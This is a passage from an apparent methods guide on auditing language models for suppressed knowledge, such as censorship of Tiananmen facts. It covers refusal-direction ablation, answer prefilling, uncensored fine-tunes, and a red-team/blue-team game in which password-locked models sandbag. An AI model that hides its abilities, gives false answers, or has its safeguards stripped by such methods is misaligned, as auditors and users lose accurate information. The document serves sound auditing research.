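Conversely, a developer can deliberately degrade a model without creating a gap between the base and chat models, as the filtering experiment shows. If the base model does worse on the suspect topic than other companies' base models, the developer may have removed texts on that topic, or state censorship may have kept them off the web.

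Evidence of intent has to come from outside the models. Pan and Xu describe Chinese rules that require developers to prevent prohibited content, check the lawfulness of training data and submit many services for a security assessment before release. They also quote a 2025 report in which China's internet regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. Regulation can therefore affect pretraining data and filters as well as post-training.

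These rules give developers a motive, but they don't show that a particular developer caused a particular loss on purpose. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four Chinese models, was also the only one from before the rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it was less restrictive. To claim intent, an auditor would need more specific evidence, such as the training examples, instructions to the people who wrote or rated them, or the developer's account of why it used them.

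## Testing the reference and reaching a verdict

A gap between the reference and the chat model can look convincing and still come from a flaw in the reference, so the auditor should test each reference before using it, starting by scoring it against an answer key. If a reference gets 85% of the facts right on the control topic but 55% on a suspect topic of matched difficulty, it may share the chat model's loss, and the raw gap would then understate that loss. The auditor should count false statements separately, because a reference such as R1-1776 can answer every question and still contradict the key.

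*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) has a suitable but small answer key of 31 facts on eight subjects sensitive in China, cross-checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. Each fact comes with false statements that a censored model would choose over it. An 8-billion-parameter model passed a neutral item on the use of troops at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but failed one on China's present censorship of the subject. A key this small can expose a badly flawed reference, but it is too imprecise for measuring an adjusted gap, because a score near 50% on 31 questions has a standard error of 9 points.

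### The secret-knowledge testbed

Casademunt and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to build a much larger answer key. They kept 10 of their 100 selected questions for tuning and tested on the other 90, which cover 12 subjects and come with over 1,500 facts. They call GPT-4.1-mini the "uncensored reference" and chose it because its abilities are similar to those of the two models they tested, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It shares no weights with either model, so its answers can't show what they would have answered without censorship.

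Some of its facts may also be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash checked them by rating its confidence in each, without consulting documents, and later graded the answers. This check would miss any mistake that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini share. A Qwen model that gave the correct account would lose credit, and a technique that made it repeat the mistake would seem to recover hidden knowledge. If 75 of 1,500 facts were wrong, a perfectly truthful model could score at most 95%. GPT-4.1-mini's own score of 97.8% mainly shows that its answers match its earlier output.

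The table below pools ten answers per question. A fact counts as mentioned if the answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: mentioned | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Writing the start of the next user message | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
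| System prompt that asks for honesty | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty in general | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction to activations | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Ablated copy | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Continuing plain text | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
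| 16 truthful examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |

None of these techniques used material on the sensitive subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from the models. Asking repeatedly helps even without the techniques. A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 44.9% of the facts on average, while ten answers together mentioned 68.8%.

The results for the smaller model show how much an ablated reference can miss. Its ablated copy scored 16 points higher than the original on facts mentioned, but the copy with honesty training scored 47 points higher. An auditor who had only the ablated copy would have found about a third as many additional facts. The choice of questions contributed to this gap. The researchers' selection method gave refusals a middling accuracy score and false answers the lowest, so the testbed contains mostly questions that the model answers falsely.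 They expect ablation would easily win on questions that the model always refuses.

Two of the techniques also worked on much larger models. With 16 examples in the prompt, the share of facts mentioned rose from 26.1% to 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41.3% to 87.4% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5% to 67.2% for Qwen3.5-397B.

### Sham treatments

These gains don't all come from encouraging honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that training their models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions with answers, also made them more truthful. Adding examples of random conversation to the prompt had a similar effect. But training on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model lowered the honesty scores. Any further training may disturb a model's censorship, and the source of the answers may matter as much as their subject.

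An auditor can measure such side effects with a sham treatment, applying the removal method to a model with no suspected loss. Suppose such a chat model scores 66% on the suspect topic and 70% on the control, and a copy ablated with the same tool and settings scores 62% and 69%. The adjusted gap is −4 − (−1) = −3 points. There was no loss to recover, so the ablation probably lowered the suspect-topic score by 3 points more than the control score. If ablation affects the audited model in the same way, its adjusted gap will be 3 points too small.

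The sham test for an uncensored fine-tune is to train the unsuspected model on the same examples. If its score on the suspect topic rises by 12 points, the examples probably taught it facts. This test requires the examples, so the company that made the fine-tune may have to run it. For a base model, the auditor can compare the base and chat versions of an unsuspected family with the same prompts. An adjusted gap well above zero would mean the questions or prompts favour base models on the suspect topic.

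Removing a random direction is a further check on ablation. Itai and colleagues generated random directions by sampling each coordinate from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so removing it barely affects refusal.

The auditor should confirm that ablating a random direction changes the model's answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction to a behaviour in which answers go off course. Ablating that direction reduced the behaviour from 21 of 50 answers to 9, while ablating a random one reduced it only to 19. The random ablation still changed the wording of 42 answers, so it altered the model's output but had little effect on the behaviour.

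Comparing against a single random direction can mislead, though. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models can tell their own answers from answers whose opening someone else had written. In several models, removing the refusal direction reduced this ability more than removing any of ten random directions did. But in Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction had about as much effect as removing the refusal direction. Even if the refusal direction had no special effect, it would rank above all ten random directions by chance about once in 11 trials. Using 19 random directions lowers this to one in 20.

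Removing a random direction also changes the model little, because activations usually have only a small component along it. Removing the direction for a harmless contrast, such as formal versus informal requests, would disturb the model more and make a stricter comparison.

### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were underperforming and on which tasks.

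| Model | Made from | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to imitate the weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless a password is present |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to underperform on security challenges when it has tools, and to use too many double negatives |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Trained it to use too many double negatives, without underperforming |
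| Maple | Mistral Large | Trained it to switch languages occasionally, without underperforming |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Added layers that do nothing, so that it looks like a larger model |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours to read answers, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only Oak correctly, suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of a weaker model.

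Anyone who compares a model with a reference could repeat the blue team's mistake about Yew. The team thought Yew's ordinary errors were deliberate because the model's apparent size led them to expect better answers. But Yew was effectively the same model as Llama 3.1 8B, which the team had as a trusted reference.

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models on demonstrations of the tasks. It fine-tuned them on one correct answer by a Claude model and measured how much they improved. Cedar improved strongly on many tasks, and the team now classified it correctly. The team also lowered its suspicion of Maple just enough to classify it correctly, but it had no time to train Oak on the security challenges and wrongly cleared it. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

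Training on one demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also raised Baobab's score on graduate-level science and the trusted Llama model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points each. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one security challenge, which raised its score by about 36 points, although the password had raised it by only 13. An auditor who treated the whole improvement as the hidden loss would have overestimated that loss almost threefold.

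Improvement after an intervention doesn't prove that a model was suppressing an ability. The improvement is the sum of the recovered loss and whatever the intervention adds to any model, such as practice with the format. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way, so models could repeat the winning moves. A sham treatment on the same task estimates how much the intervention would add to any model.

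A model may still be sandbagging if removing its refusals doesn't raise its scores. When the blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved, and most scores declined. Earlier studies had sometimes recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training examples more similar to the test. Adding noise to the weights gave ambiguous results. The best score under noise was on average 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not.

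The game had only one blue team and ten models, counting an easier trial round, which is too few to estimate error rates. Its rules also barred the team from working out which original models the five came from, so the team couldn't compare them with a base model. It might have done better with that comparison.

### Small losses that nobody planted

Chat models also show small losses that nobody is known to have trained into them. When a medical question includes a detail implying that the user is a criminal, models tend to give less detailed advice than when the detail is innocent, even if answers that refuse or dwell on ethics are excluded. The remaining advice is no less likely to be correct. Models also cite somewhat fewer papers for such users in reviews of scientific literature, but this effect is less consistent. Limited tests of code found no difference.

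The effects are small and may have another cause. A model may be refusing part of the request without announcing it, or the added detail may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the user's intentions. The medical test also rewards long answers. Still, versions of the models modified to stop refusing show a similar loss, so an auditor using an ablated reference would find almost no gap.

### Planting a loss of known size

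The most demanding test of a method uses a planted degradation. The auditor trains a degradation into a chat model not suspected of having one, runs the whole audit on it, and compares the measured degradation with the true one.

The red team's password is a good way to measure the true loss, because the degraded score can be compared with the undegraded score the model gets when given the password. Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 points and the difference was statistically significant over 100 questions. Without a password, the auditor couldn't be sure that the training had hidden an ability rather than destroyed it.

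Models trained to have a hidden behaviour often don't show it reliably. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models, made for comparing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models against criteria set in advance. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the 95% confidence interval had to put its rate at least 20 points above that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 met both criteria. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model with a planted behaviour should also keep its general abilities and produce natural output, and some earlier studies measured neither.

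The training can also change more than the auditor intended. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nearly every model trained on harmful examples has a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Most controls hardly changed, shifting by at most 0.09 on the paper's scale, but one trained on secure code shifted by 0.275. Part of the change in its harmful counterpart may therefore have come from training on code in general. For a planted loss about Tibet, the control would be trained on the same questions with correct answers.

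An audit needs losses of several sizes, including zero. If the measured gap rises roughly in a straight line,

measured gap = a + s × true loss

where a is the gap the method finds when there is no loss, and s is the share of a loss that it recovers. Suppose a is 2 points and s is 0.75. A measured gap of 17 points then corresponds to a loss of (17 − 2)/0.75 = 20 points.

This conversion assumes that the real loss resembles the planted one. If the auditor plants only refusals, an ablated reference may recover nearly all of that loss but miss most of a real loss that consists of false statements. The plant should therefore contain refusals, stock answers, omissions and false statements in about the proportions found in the audited model. The training method matters too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used different methods to train the same behaviours into models and found large differences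 in how easily tools that examine a model's internals could detect them. An auditor should plant the loss using at least two training methods and report the worst result.

### A decision procedure

In the table below, a reference is "better" if its adjusted gap is positive, has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and is larger than the gaps among the control topics. The table applies only to references that passed the tests above. The auditor has to calculate the gaps separately for the questions the chat model answered and the ones it refused.

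| Base model | Uncensored fine-tune | Ablated model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, including on answered questions | Better on many of the same questions | Any result | Topic-specific loss from post-training |
| Better only on refused questions | Better only on refused questions | Better only on refused questions | Refusal |
| Missing or unreliable | Any result | Better only on refused questions | Refusal, from an unknown stage of training |
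| No better | Better | No better | No verdict |
| Better | No better | No better | No verdict without further tests |

If the result changes sign with the prompt format, the grader or the control topic, there is no verdict whatever the references show.

A verdict of topic-specific loss requires the base model, to distinguish the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. It also requires the fine-tune or other evidence, in case the base model did better only because its prompt was easier. The base model and the fine-tune have different weaknesses, so if both answer the same questions correctly, a shared flaw is unlikely to be the reason. The ablated model's answers can't override theirs, because false statements can survive ablation.

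"Refusal" is a narrower verdict. It means that the chat model withholds answers, and that the audit found no evidence that the answers it does give are worse.

If only the fine-tune does better than the chat model, its training examples may have supplied the facts. If the base model is the only one that does better, the auditor can give the chat model openings of documents to continue. The evidence still supports a topic-specific loss if the chat model's continuations include facts that it omits from its answers, and this happens much less on the control topic.

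If no reference does better than the audited model, the auditor can report that the audit found no loss and name the smallest planted loss it reliably detected. A negative result has little value without planted losses.

### A case with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor asks a chat model and its three references 400 questions on a suspect topic and 400 on a control topic. The chat model refuses 60 of the questions on the suspect topic and none on the control topic. All figures here are invented.

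| Model | Suspect topic | Control topic | Adjusted gap | Right among the 60 refused | Right among the other 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 48% | 72% | | 0 | 192 |
| Base model | 58% | 64% | 18 points | 42 | 190 |
| Uncensored fine-tune | 66% | 71% | 19 points | 40 | 224 |
| Ablated model | 55% | 70% | 9 points | 36 | 184 |

All three references do better overall and answer more than half of the refused questions correctly. The next step is to look at the 340 questions the chat model answered.

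The chat model got 56.5% of these right and the fine-tune 65.9%. The fine-tune trails the chat model by 1 point on the control topic, so its adjusted gap on the answered questions is 9.4 + 1 = 10.4 points. The base model got 55.9% right but trails by 8 points on the control topic, so its adjusted gap is 7.4 points. The standard error is about 3.5 points, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3.5 to 17 points for the fine-tune and 0.5 to 14 for the base model. If the control topics differ from each other by up to 5 points, both gaps are large enough to count. The ablated model's adjusted gap is −0.4 points, so it shows no loss on these questions.

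Before the audit, the auditor had tested the method on a model not suspected of degradation. The measured gap from the base model was 2 points with no planted loss and 17 points with a planted loss of 20 points. The 18-point gap in the real audit therefore corresponds to a loss of 20 × (18 − 2)/(17 − 2), or about 21 points. With the ablated reference, the same two tests gave gaps of −3 and 9 points, so the 9-point gap in the real audit corresponds to a loss of 20 points.

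The two estimates agree closely, but each is uncertain. If every adjusted gap has a standard error of 3.3 points, the confidence interval for the estimate from the base model runs from about 9 to 34 points. Adding questions to the planted tests would narrow the interval, since about half of the uncertainty comes from those tests.

If the fine-tune also correctly answered many of the questions where the base model beat the chat model, the verdict is that post-training caused a topic-specific loss and that refusals are a substantial part of it. The same data would have supported a verdict of refusal with only the ablated model, and no verdict with only the fine-tune.

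### Models whose weights are not public

When a developer releases neither the weights nor the base model, an auditor can still compare the model's own responses across topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) does this for 19 models, using 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. It measures how far compliance drops from requests about benign claims to requests about these. Ten models showed a drop of less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the claims about China (83%) than on the benign ones (70%), so its caution seems to apply to politics in general.

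Such tests must count evasions as well as refusals, because the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

An auditor can also look for signs that the model has the facts by repeating questions or putting truthful examples in the prompt, both of which can be done through an ordinary interface. Casademunt and colleagues also found that a model can often judge whether its own answers are truthful. When they showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if they were another model's, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones. The smaller Qwen model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers and 29.0% of its truthful ones.

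Asking a model whether it hides its abilities is much less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions and Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other models made no false confessions.

None of these methods can trace a loss to post-training, and a filter outside the model could produce the same results. At most, they show that the service answers worse on one subject, and perhaps that the model can do better. To go further, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation, such as supervised access to the base model and checkpoints from post-training.

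### What an audit report should disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and see which choices affected the verdict. Fafuła sets a useful standard. He recorded a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, for every file of weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. He also listed every departure from his registered plan, down to a wrong start date. An audit report should include:

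- Models: the exact version, source and hash of each model, its numerical precision, the serving software and the dates of the tests. For a closed model, the name of the service and any visible filters.
- Prompts: the text that each model received after formatting, the sampling settings, the length limit and the number of attempts per question.
- Questions and answer key: how the auditor chose the questions, whether any model's answers influenced the choice, and which document supports each fact. The auditor may hold back some questions so that developers can't train on them.
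- Scores: all results by model and topic, with refusals, evasions, false statements and unfinished answers in separate columns.
- Graders: their identity, and their error rates on answers that people also graded, for each model and topic.
- Tests of the references: the results of sham treatments, random directions and planted losses, including failed attempts.
- Plan and interests: what the auditor decided before seeing the data, what changed afterwards, and whether the auditor sells a rival model or a remedy.

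The verdict should name the model version, the language and the subject. Another auditor can check the claim that "the 16-bit weights answer questions in Chinese about the 1989 protests worse than their base model's knowledge would allow", but "the model is censored" doesn't specify which copy, questions or comparison the auditor meant.
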